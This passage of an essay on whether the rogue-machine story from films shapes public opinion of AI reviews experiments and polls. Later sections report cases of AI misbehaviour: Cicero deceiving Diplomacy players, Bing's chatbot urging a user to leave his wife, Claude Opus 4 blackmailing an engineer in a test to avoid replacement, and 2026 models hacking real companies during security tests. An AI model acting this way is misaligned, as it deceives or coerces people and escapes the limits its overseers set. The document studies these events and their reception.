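- an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri;
- two real household robots with a roughly human shape;
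- a Terminator, the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the robot villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*.

The outcome was the survey's score for support, which runs from 0 to 4 and combines answers about developing, funding and banning AI.

The texts had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the progress text, 2.50 among those who read no extra text, and 2.41 among those who read only the Pandora's box text. Only the difference between the two text groups was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues had predicted that the pictures of Skynet and Ultron would lower support, but by themselves the pictures had no detectable effect on average.

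The combination of text and picture did matter. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the Pandora's box text and saw pictures of Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the progress text and saw pictures of the Echo Dot and Siri.

The researchers found an interaction, meaning that the effect of the picture depended on the text. If a picture of the Terminator frightened people by itself, support should have fallen whatever they were reading, and if the text and the picture had separate effects, the two would have just added up. The published averages imply that people who read the Pandora's box text with any other picture, or with none, scored about 2.5, the same as people who read no extra text. So a warning that AI might end humanity seems to have lowered support mainly when Skynet and Ultron accompanied it.

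This is roughly what one would expect from resonance, since the picture reminds people of a story and the text applies that story to real AI. Bingaman and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not have known enough about AI to interpret the pictures alone, or may have found them ambiguous.

The Terminator is more ambiguous than campaigners tend to assume. In the second film, a Terminator protects a boy from a more advanced machine. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked Americans how various films and games portray AI. Only 35% called the *Terminator* series negative, while 40% called it a mixture of positive and negative, and 16% called it positive.

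The interaction between text and picture is the best experimental evidence that the rogue-machine story adds to people's doubts about AI, but this evidence isn't very strong. The interaction explained only about 1% of the variation in support, and the researchers had made no firm prediction about whether texts and pictures would interact. Each of the 16 groups had only about 120 people. With groups that small, chance alone would typically leave the highest and lowest averages about 0.3 points apart, but the actual gap was 0.48. However, the text and the picture matched in both the groups with the highest and lowest averages, which would be quite a coincidence if the result were noise.

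The experiment also can't show that people were responding to the story. Skynet's robots and Ultron look frightening, and a picture of an unknown but equally menacing robot might have lowered support just as much. Researchers could test this by adding such a picture and asking participants afterwards whether they recognised the characters. If the story matters, the famous villains should have a larger effect than the unknown robot, mostly among people who recognised them. The survey measured support for AI, so we also don't know whether people in the group with the lowest support had become more worried about a takeover or just less keen on paying for research.

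An experiment in Obozintsev's University of Delaware thesis tested the same two frames and found an even smaller effect, with almost no change in people's opinions of AI. The one clear result was that combining a progress message with a Pandora's box warning produced stronger positive emotions. Yet when participants wrote about AI in their own words, their answers suggested that threatening computers and killer robots from films gave them a foundation for understanding it. People can evidently use films to explain what AI is without those films determining whether they approve of it.

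### The phrase "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, should be an easier case for the ready-story view. They are machines that can kill, and the coalition that wants to ban them calls itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Critics have accused the coalition of using Hollywood to frighten people.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published the study in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. Some people answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half the sample were asked which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, before they gave their views on the weapons. The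 other half were asked afterwards.

In the sample as a whole, neither changing the weapons' name nor asking about films first significantly affected how people felt about the weapons. Few mentioned science fiction when they explained their answers. According to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an earlier article by Carpenter, most opponents gave moral reasons. They thought a human should make the judgment, someone should be accountable for mistakes, or a tyrant could misuse such machines.

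The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely than others to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger when questions about the films came first, as a reminder. The difference between heavy viewers and others is only a correlation, because people chose how much science fiction to watch. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because it comes from comparing heavy viewers with other heavy viewers. It also fits the ready-story view well, since a reminder should have the most effect on people who have seen many of these films.

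But the result may be fragile. Carpenter's 2014 article describes what seems to be the same survey, and reports that neither having seen such films nor the reminder made a significant difference. If it is the same survey, the effect among heavy viewers emerged only from a later, closer analysis of the same answers. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an apparent effect in one of them, so the experiment should be repeated on a new sample before anyone relies on the result.

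A defender of the ready-story view could reasonably reply to the null results that a machine that decides by itself to kill people already sounds like the Terminator, whatever the survey calls it. The phrase "killer robots" may then add nothing, because both groups would already have the story in mind. This could be true, but then changing the label would not test the view.

Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that American films and series portray armed robots in many ways, and that plenty of these robots are not out to destroy humanity. Yet people talking about autonomous weapons keep bringing up robot uprisings like the one in *The Terminator*. Carpenter suspects that they do so because they are already uneasy about machines that kill, which would mean that the unease leads people to the story rather than the other way around. Researchers could check by interviewing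 the same people twice. If the story causes the unease, people who bring up the uprising in the first interview should have become more uneasy by the second. If Carpenter is right, people who are uneasy in the first interview should be more likely to bring up the uprising in the second.

People may react more to news of a real development than to a reminder of a film. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, a preprint about online platforms where AI programs talk to one another without people, notes that science fiction has long imagined machines conspiring in private. It reports that learning about such platforms was enough to make people see AI as more of a threat to humanity's existence, especially if they used AI heavily. Such a platform might worry someone who had never seen a film, so the result doesn't show that the resemblance to fiction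 caused the worry.

### A friendly robot and a burglar

If hostile film robots can make people more afraid, friendly ones should be able to reassure them. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students one of two films. Excluding those who already knew the films or dropped out, 56 students took part. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is also science fiction but has no robots, follows three journalists investigating a man who says he can travel through time. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

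Afterwards, the students answered questions about robots that care for old people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such a robot would do, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large about two weeks later. So a single film can give people a lasting picture of a technology they have never encountered.

It did not, however, make them noticeably more willing to use one. The average difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 two weeks later, and either could easily be due to chance. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots suited their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues therefore argue that the film raised willingness indirectly, and because of this result the study is sometimes taken as evidence that films make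 robots more acceptable.

That argument is weaker than the result about clarity, because the experiment randomly assigned which film each student saw but not how they felt about robots in old age. Someone who already likes gadgets might say both that robots suit them and that they would be willing to own one. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off, which would cancel out the benefit for others. With only 56 students, the experiment could have missed a change of half a point in either direction.

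Mara and Appel had earlier compared a short story about a robot with a leaflet about the same robot. According to Appel and colleagues, people who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human to them. This suggests that making a machine seem human doesn't always frighten people, though eeriness is not the same as fear of a takeover.

The *Robot and Frank* experiment suggests that films might teach people what a robot is without directly changing their opinion of it. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention might have had a worse effect on attitudes, but they didn't test one. The obvious next experiment is to show *The Terminator* to people who have never seen it.

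A film like that may have a smaller effect than one set in an ordinary house. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and others in which people read stories containing true and false claims, then took a general knowledge quiz. People drew on both realistic and fantastic stories in their answers, but less on the fantastic ones. Viewers may similarly keep a time-travelling assassin separate from what they believe about real machines.

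### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Seeing a single picture or film may not be enough to change anyone's mind about AI. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed cultivation theory, the idea that repeated exposure to media portrayals slowly shapes what people believe about the world. For example, heavy viewers of crime dramas might come to think that crime is more common than it is. The theory predicts that people who have seen many hostile machines on screen will be more afraid of AI.

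Some surveys link science fiction to fear of AI. Liang and Lee (2017) found that about 26% of a representative sample of 1,541 American adults had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. People with more exposure to science fiction were more likely to be afraid. But those who feared robots also tended to fear other things, such as unemployment. Some people are more anxious than others, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether fiction made them so.

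Other surveys have found the opposite, or no relationship. In Brewer and colleagues' panel, science-fiction viewers showed no general tendency to become more hostile to AI. A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults covered two technologies that exist only in fiction, copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, even though several episodes of *Black Mirror* show people tormenting copied minds. Each step up on a four-step measure of viewing went with about 0.3 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale. Following science and technology news predicted support at least as well. Total time spent watching television and films didn't predict it, so the result is specific to science fiction.

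A general enthusiasm for technology could easily lead someone to watch science fiction, read science news and support bold projects such as making Mars habitable, even though few people probably choose television programmes because of their views on Mars. The surveys that link science fiction to fear have a similar weakness, because people may seek out stories about things that already frighten them.

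In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans where they got information about AI. Entertainment was named by 560, almost as many as the 572 who named the news. Those who named entertainment were not significantly more or less likely to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that AI could replace workers and spy on people, but so were those who named the news.

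People's views of AI were more closely related to whether they thought entertainment portrays it realistically than to whether they learned from those portrayals. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and leave out people who were unsure whether the portrayals are realistic. The figures for optimism and affection also leave out people who gave neutral answers to those questions.

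| Belief | Think entertainment portrays AI realistically | Think it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| They could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| They are optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who found the portrayals realistic were slightly more likely to think AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues report this relationship as significant, but a five-point gap between groups of these sizes could easily be due to chance, so the reported significance may depend on the people who were unsure. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI, by a much larger margin, which needs explaining if films make people pessimistic about it.

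One explanation is that "entertainment" includes many friendly robots. When Nader and colleagues offered a list of images that might come to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Someone who thinks *Wall-E* is realistic has reason to be hopeful. Another explanation is that some people find AI exciting in general, and so expect more of everything from it, including romance and apocalypse. But that wouldn't explain why they were less worried about jobs and surveillance. Perhaps people who think of AI in terms of films pay less attention to these more ordinary dangers, as critics of takeover stories have long complained.

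Since the correlations point in both directions, asking whether "science fiction" makes people afraid of AI isn't very useful. Science fiction includes both Skynet and C-3PO, and the number of hours someone watches doesn't show which kind of machine they saw. A better survey would ask people which machines they remember best and how each story ended, then test whether the endings predict their views of AI.

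### When everyone already knows the story

The larger problem is that these studies test exposure to films and images, while the ready-story view is about having the story in mind. The Budapest students showed that people can know a plot without having seen the film, so even a perfect measure of viewing would miss some people who know the story.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same difficulty in medicine in 1985. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cancer, but it couldn't explain why one person fell ill and another didn't, because everyone smoked. In the same way, the rogue-machine story might raise worry about AI across the whole population, while differences in viewing habits explained almost none of the variation in worry between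 people.

That would reconcile the view with the weak correlations, but the claim that the rogue-machine story raises everyone's concern is hard to support or refute until someone finds a population that doesn't know the plot. Rose could point to populations in which few people smoked. The nearest equivalents for the rogue-machine story are other countries and earlier times, and these differ in so many other ways that comparing them settles little.

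The best way to study the effect of learning a danger story, as opposed to being reminded of one, is probably to study children. Many eight-year-olds have talked to a voice assistant but don't yet know the plot of *The Terminator*. With their parents' permission, researchers could show some of them a suitable story about a machine that turns on its makers, and others an equally exciting story with a different villain. A few months later, they could ask both groups about a new robot. If the first group were more wary of it, we would finally have evidence about what learning the story does.

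The null results still count against the stronger claim that briefly reminding people of Hollywood films is enough to turn them against AI. Critics of the killer robots campaign assumed this, and so do people who complain about Terminator pictures in newspapers.

### Campaigners and presidents

Films could also matter by influencing a few powerful people. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, believes films have influenced the debate on these weapons. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, he is struck by how often the *Terminator* films come up in discussions, and wonders whether we would fear such machines if science fiction hadn't prepared us to. Scharre has attended many of these discussions, so his impression is some evidence, but he offers no test of it.

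Carpenter studied this more systematically for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), interviewing leading campaigners and observing important campaign events. Some of what the campaigners said, which also appears in the 2014 article for Good Authority, is nearly the opposite of what their critics supposed. Scientists had been warning about autonomous weapons since about 2007. When their organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. The campaign didn't begin until April 2013.

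After the campaign began, the campaigners adopted the name "killer robots" partly because journalists were already using such language. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to wearing an insult as armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction first and then move on to real weapons. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, only defenders of the weapons mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate, and they did so to make the campaigners' arguments look like hype. Carpenter adds in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's member organisations, made most of the comparisons with science fiction.

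This is good evidence about cause, because the people who made the decision explained why. It supports the view that a familiar story can make a danger harder to take seriously. But the campaigners expected other people to find the danger silly, and did not find it silly themselves. The survey by Young and Carpenter suggests that they worried more than they needed to, at least about the public.

The best-known case of a film influencing a president is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting about something else, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen.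 Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

Each step here led to the next, so the film very probably caused the review, or at least brought it forward. But Reagan asked about someone breaking into a computer, not about a computer turning on its makers. The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about insecure computers since 1967. *WarGames* therefore brought an expert's warning to a president who might never have read it, rather than creating a fear out of nothing. The review also found that the danger was real; otherwise Reagan's question would probably have led to nothing more.

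The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

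The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already preparing an executive order. Biden had also discussed AI with experts in June. Reed said other things had alarmed Biden too, including fake pictures of himself and software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The film may have made Biden keener to sign the order, but his staff would almost certainly have written one anyway.

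## Events that resembled the rogue-machine story and what opinion did next

The rogue AI that Biden watched was fictional, but since 2017 real AI systems have several times done things that resembled scenes from such films. If people worry more about AI when events resemble the familiar story, polls taken after these events should show more concern. The best evidence would come from pollsters asking the same questions shortly before and after an event, and finding that concern about an AI takeover rose more than concern about jobs or privacy. Almost no such evidence exists, because most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, as Our World in Data points out, and few pollsters repeat a question often enough to show a trend.

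The table rates six events on the five parts of the story, with "partly" counting as half. The ratings are rough and were made in hindsight, like the earlier ones for AlphaFold and ChatGPT.

| Event | One machine | Speech | Own goals | Power over vital systems | Turn against makers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's negotiation bots, 2017 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 |
| Google's LaMDA, June 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2½ |
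| Meta's Cicero, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3 |
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail test, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Intrusions during security tests, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | 2 |

If fit were all that mattered, the blackmail test would have caused the most concern, and Cicero about as much as Bing's chatbot.

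### Facebook's bots and their "secret language"

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargain in English. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items and wasn't given the other's. The bots first learned to imitate negotiations between people, then practised winning more points. When both bots learned at the same time, their English degenerated into strings like "balls have zero to me to me", because the scoring didn't reward them for staying readable. The researchers avoided this by training only one bot while the other stayed fixed.

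The first reports were calm. On 21 June, Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me to me...'* (2017) presented the bots' language as a curiosity. About six weeks later, other outlets treated the same result as an emergency. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), Britain's *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected more headlines, including "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins", and complained of too many references to *The Terminator*.

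The facts were the same as in June, but journalists had added a story about frightened engineers shutting the bots down. Nobody at Facebook had panicked. One researcher explained, in a remark reprinted by The Independent, that they wanted bots that could talk to people. Another, Dhruv Batra, suggested that they had reprogrammed the bots rather than shut them down, according to *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017). The bots had also learned to feign interest in an item so that giving it up would look like a sacrifice. The alarming headlines were about the bots' babble, although this bluffing was arguably closer to HAL's behavior.

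The episode is good evidence that a familiar plot can turn a minor result into news. But the plot was just as familiar in June, so it can't explain why the alarm came at the end of July, possibly because Elon Musk and Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had just quarrelled in public about whether AI endangers humanity. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about AI before and after the headlines, so we don't know whether the story made anyone more worried.

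### LaMDA's fear of being switched off

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been checking whether LaMDA produced hateful language, and started asking it about itself. It replied that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, also says it is afraid when an astronaut is disconnecting it.

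LaMDA worked much as ChatGPT does, and Lemoine asked it leading questions. He told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained on human conversation will often produce replies that agree with such a suggestion. Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

The news spread around the world, but many articles were about whether a program can have feelings and whether Lemoine had fooled himself. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and wasn't warning people about it. A frightened machine that wants to be treated well resembles the gentle Andrew of *Bicentennial Man* at least as much as HAL, so the table may overstate how well LaMDA fits the rogue-machine story.

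Pew's measure of public concern about AI hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. If the LaMDA story raised concern in June 2022, the effect had disappeared by December or something else had cancelled it out. Nobody seems to have tracked concern about an AI takeover that year.

### Cicero's lies and Bing's declaration of love

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays the board game *Diplomacy*. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once, so any of them can break a promise. Cicero has two main parts. One predicts what each player will do, using the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. The other is a language model that writes messages to suit the chosen plan. Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games, and it finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one.

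Meta had tried to make Cicero honest by training it to describe moves it intended to make. But in a 2024 review of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to trick England and then promised England its support. In another game a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

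Cicero talked people into trusting it and then betrayed them, yet it caused little alarm. Pew's survey three weeks after the announcement shows no sign of any. One explanation is that players expect betrayal in *Diplomacy*, so a treacherous program is just playing well. Another is that the public couldn't talk to Cicero, and that ChatGPT appeared eight days after the announcement and took over the news. In a survey by Ladak and colleagues, Americans rated Cicero higher than any other AI system for planning and self-control, so people can see it as an agent once they hear about it. Cicero is therefore evidence that fitting the rogue-machine story is not enough to cause public concern, at least when few people hear of the system and its bad behaviour stays inside a game.

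In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot for about two hours. He asked it to imagine its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and it listed destructive things such a self might do, including hacking into computers. Later it called itself Sydney, said that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It had also told a student who had published its hidden instructions that he was a threat to it. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse it or draw out a tone the company hadn't intended, and soon limited users to five questions per conversation.

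In the table, Bing's chatbot matches the story no better than Cicero does, and it did much less because it only talked. But the list of five parts leaves out that the chatbot misbehaved in an ordinary product made by a famous company, and that anyone could read the transcript.

The episode happened during the eight months in which Pew's figure for public concern jumped, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of ChatGPT's spread and that spring's warnings. The first useful figure for takeover concern comes from 3 April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, and the open letter calling for a pause had appeared less than two weeks before. Later that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI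 did.

Later results for the question are more informative. The second figure in the table comes from YouGov (2023), the third from a survey with the same wording, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the last two from YouGov.

| When people answered | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
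| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about an AI takeover fell by ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, while Pew's figure for overall concern did not change. If Bing's chatbot had taught people to see AI as a rogue machine, one would expect fear of a takeover to outlast general unease. However, the April 2023 figure may have been unusually high, because the question came third in a short poll while the open letter was still in the news.

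### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released an AI model, Claude Opus 4, and a report on its behavior in safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read its email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails implied that the new system shared its values.

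This closely matches the plot of *2001*, in which HAL learns that the crew may disconnect it and acts first. The resemblance is partly due to the test's design, since Anthropic's researchers left the model little choice except to accept replacement or resort to blackmail. When the model had more options, it tended to prefer gentler ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. No real person was threatened, but many headlines left this out, and a reader could easily have thought that the model had blackmailed an Anthropic engineer. In June the company reported that models from several other developers behaved similarly in tests of this kind.

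YouGov's surveys before and after the blackmail test come closest to a proper comparison for any event up to 2025. Concern about an AI takeover rose by six points between March and late June 2025. That rise is near the limit of what chance could produce, because each survey had a margin of error of about four points.

But worries that have little to do with blackmail grew by nearly as much over the same months. YouGov found five-point rises in the shares of people who were very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of human creativity, deepfakes, and less face-to-face contact. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose by six points between April and June, but it had also risen by six between December and March, when no comparable event was in the news. Most of the rise in takeover concern therefore looks like part of a general turn against AI. The blackmail test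 may have added a little, which would be consistent with the modest version of the ready-story view.

Pew Research Center was also interviewing people in June 2025, about three weeks after the news, and found that 50% were more concerned than excited, slightly below the level of August 2023. Concern about a takeover does not seem to have kept climbing either. In a YouGov poll from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The wording is different, but it covers other technologies as well as AI, so it would probably produce a higher figure than a question about AI alone.

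### Models that broke into real companies

In 2026, events resembling the rogue-machine story happened in real life. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them complete their task.

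Other companies soon made similar disclosures. Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but hadn't tried to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and in September the *Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three.

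Accounts differ on how well this event fits the rogue-machine story. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report, begins by calling it the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction" and adds that the technology apparently chose Hugging Face as a target by itself. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, interprets the event in almost the opposite way, arguing that the models were trying to score well on a test, as OpenAI wanted, and that nobody had told them not to cheat by hacking a company. If so, the models had no goals of their own and did not turn against anyone, so the event has very little in common with the rogue-machine story.

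Both readings have some merit. The models pursued a goal their makers had set, but used means their makers would have forbidden. Campaigners who worry about instrumental convergence would say they expect a real takeover to begin this way. Someone who knows only the films might find it reassuring that the models weren't seeking power.

Headline writers mostly preferred the more dramatic version, as in The National's *AI model escapes and hacks another company during testing* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*. The *Indian Express* called the Google incidents a "breakout". But the headline of Sinkewicz's (2026) Fox Business article, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, used neither "escape" nor "rogue", and CNN's headline about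 Meta was equally plain.

Nobody seems to have published a proper count of this language. Of ten headlines about OpenAI's disclosure from one web search, seven described the models as escaping, breaking out or going rogue, and none mentioned Skynet. The search included the word "escaped", which favours such headlines, so the true share is probably lower. Skynet did appear in headlines about two babbling bots in 2017. Editors may not need a film reference when the events already resemble a film plot.

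Experts disagreed about how worried to be. Nate Soares called the incident a "warning shot" against making models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has long described its models as dangerous, which investors take to mean powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had some reason to tolerate frightening headlines.

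### Polls before and after the intrusions

Polls on three questions about AI in general allow a comparison of opinion before and after July 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers from February to a question about how fast AI is advancing. Ortutay and Sanders report answers to nearly the same question from an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares confidence in AI in late 2024 and August 2026.

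| Opinion | Before July 2026 | After OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 53% |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% | 64% |
| AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | About 46% | 46% |

On these measures, overall opinion did not change after a series of real intrusions by AI models, even though they were reported in the language of escape and rebellion. This is strong evidence against the claim that an event resembling the rogue-machine story is enough to raise public concern. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such an event raises concern about an AI takeover, because a person can fear a takeover in thirty years and still expect AI to be useful at work tomorrow.

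Engagious' focus groups suggest that many people may not have heard the news either. The averages may therefore have stayed flat because the news didn't reach enough people, rather than because it failed to worry those it reached.

The larger increases came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Quinnipiac respondents choosing more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good overall rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Semafor had reported this result by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, so Gallup almost certainly finished its interviews before the disclosure.

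Worry about jobs explains this rise better than fear of rogue machines does. Gallup found the biggest change among people aged 18 to 29, of whom 47% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year before. In the same group, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also connects young people's growing concern with work.

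### Takeover concern in September 2026

More polls about an AI takeover appeared in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

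We can't directly compare these numbers with the much smaller share of voters (27%) who told Jain's pollsters in May and June that human extinction from AI was likely, because someone can be concerned about a danger, or see a moderate risk of it, without thinking it likely. The September releases don't give earlier answers to the same questions. Pollsters tend to ask about a takeover when it is in the news, so there are many figures from after an event and hardly any from before it.

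The exception is YouGov's question about AI ending humanity. Liberals have become much more worried about this since 2023, and conservatives have not. In September 2026, YouGov found that more than 43% of each group was worried, compared with 43% of all Americans in June 2025. This concern had therefore probably risen overall, unless moderates had become much less worried. We can't tell how much of this happened after July.

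The story is a poor explanation of the rise in concern because Democrats and Republicans had access to the same news of the intrusions but reacted differently. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI had fallen from 56% to 44% since late 2024, while Republicans' had risen from 45% to 56%. These changes cancelled out, so the average in the table didn't move. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and people may have formed their view of AI based on whether they trust him. Party loyalty could also affect how people interpret an event that fits the story, so that the same news reminds one person of HAL and strikes another as an excuse for regulation.

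Industry warnings are the other obvious cause. By mid-September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and a researcher had left Anthropic over the danger to humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the public as believing what AI leaders had told it. A poll reported by Reuters in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about companies wanting slower development, and that 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters called this a new high, but the pollsters had been asking only since March, and a three-point change is well within the margin of error.

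The effects of the intrusions and the warnings on public opinion are hard to separate, because people who warn about AI now have real incidents to cite. When Soares calls a break-in a warning shot, a listener hears an event that fits the rogue-machine story, a prominent person's opinion and a news report at once.

### Bursts and lasting changes

If an event has a lasting effect, the effect should still show up months later in an ordinary week. The Facebook bots and LaMDA drew only bursts of attention that ended with the news coverage, and as far as anyone can tell, so did the blackmail test.

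The rise of 2023 is harder to classify, because it lasted on some measures and faded on others. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was still 52% in June 2026. Reuters and Ipsos found 68% worried about the increased use of AI in 2023 and 73% in June 2026, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). But the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, and concern about an AI takeover also fell. Differences between the questions may explain some of this. People who have got used to AI might still be uneasy about it but no longer expect it to do more harm than good.

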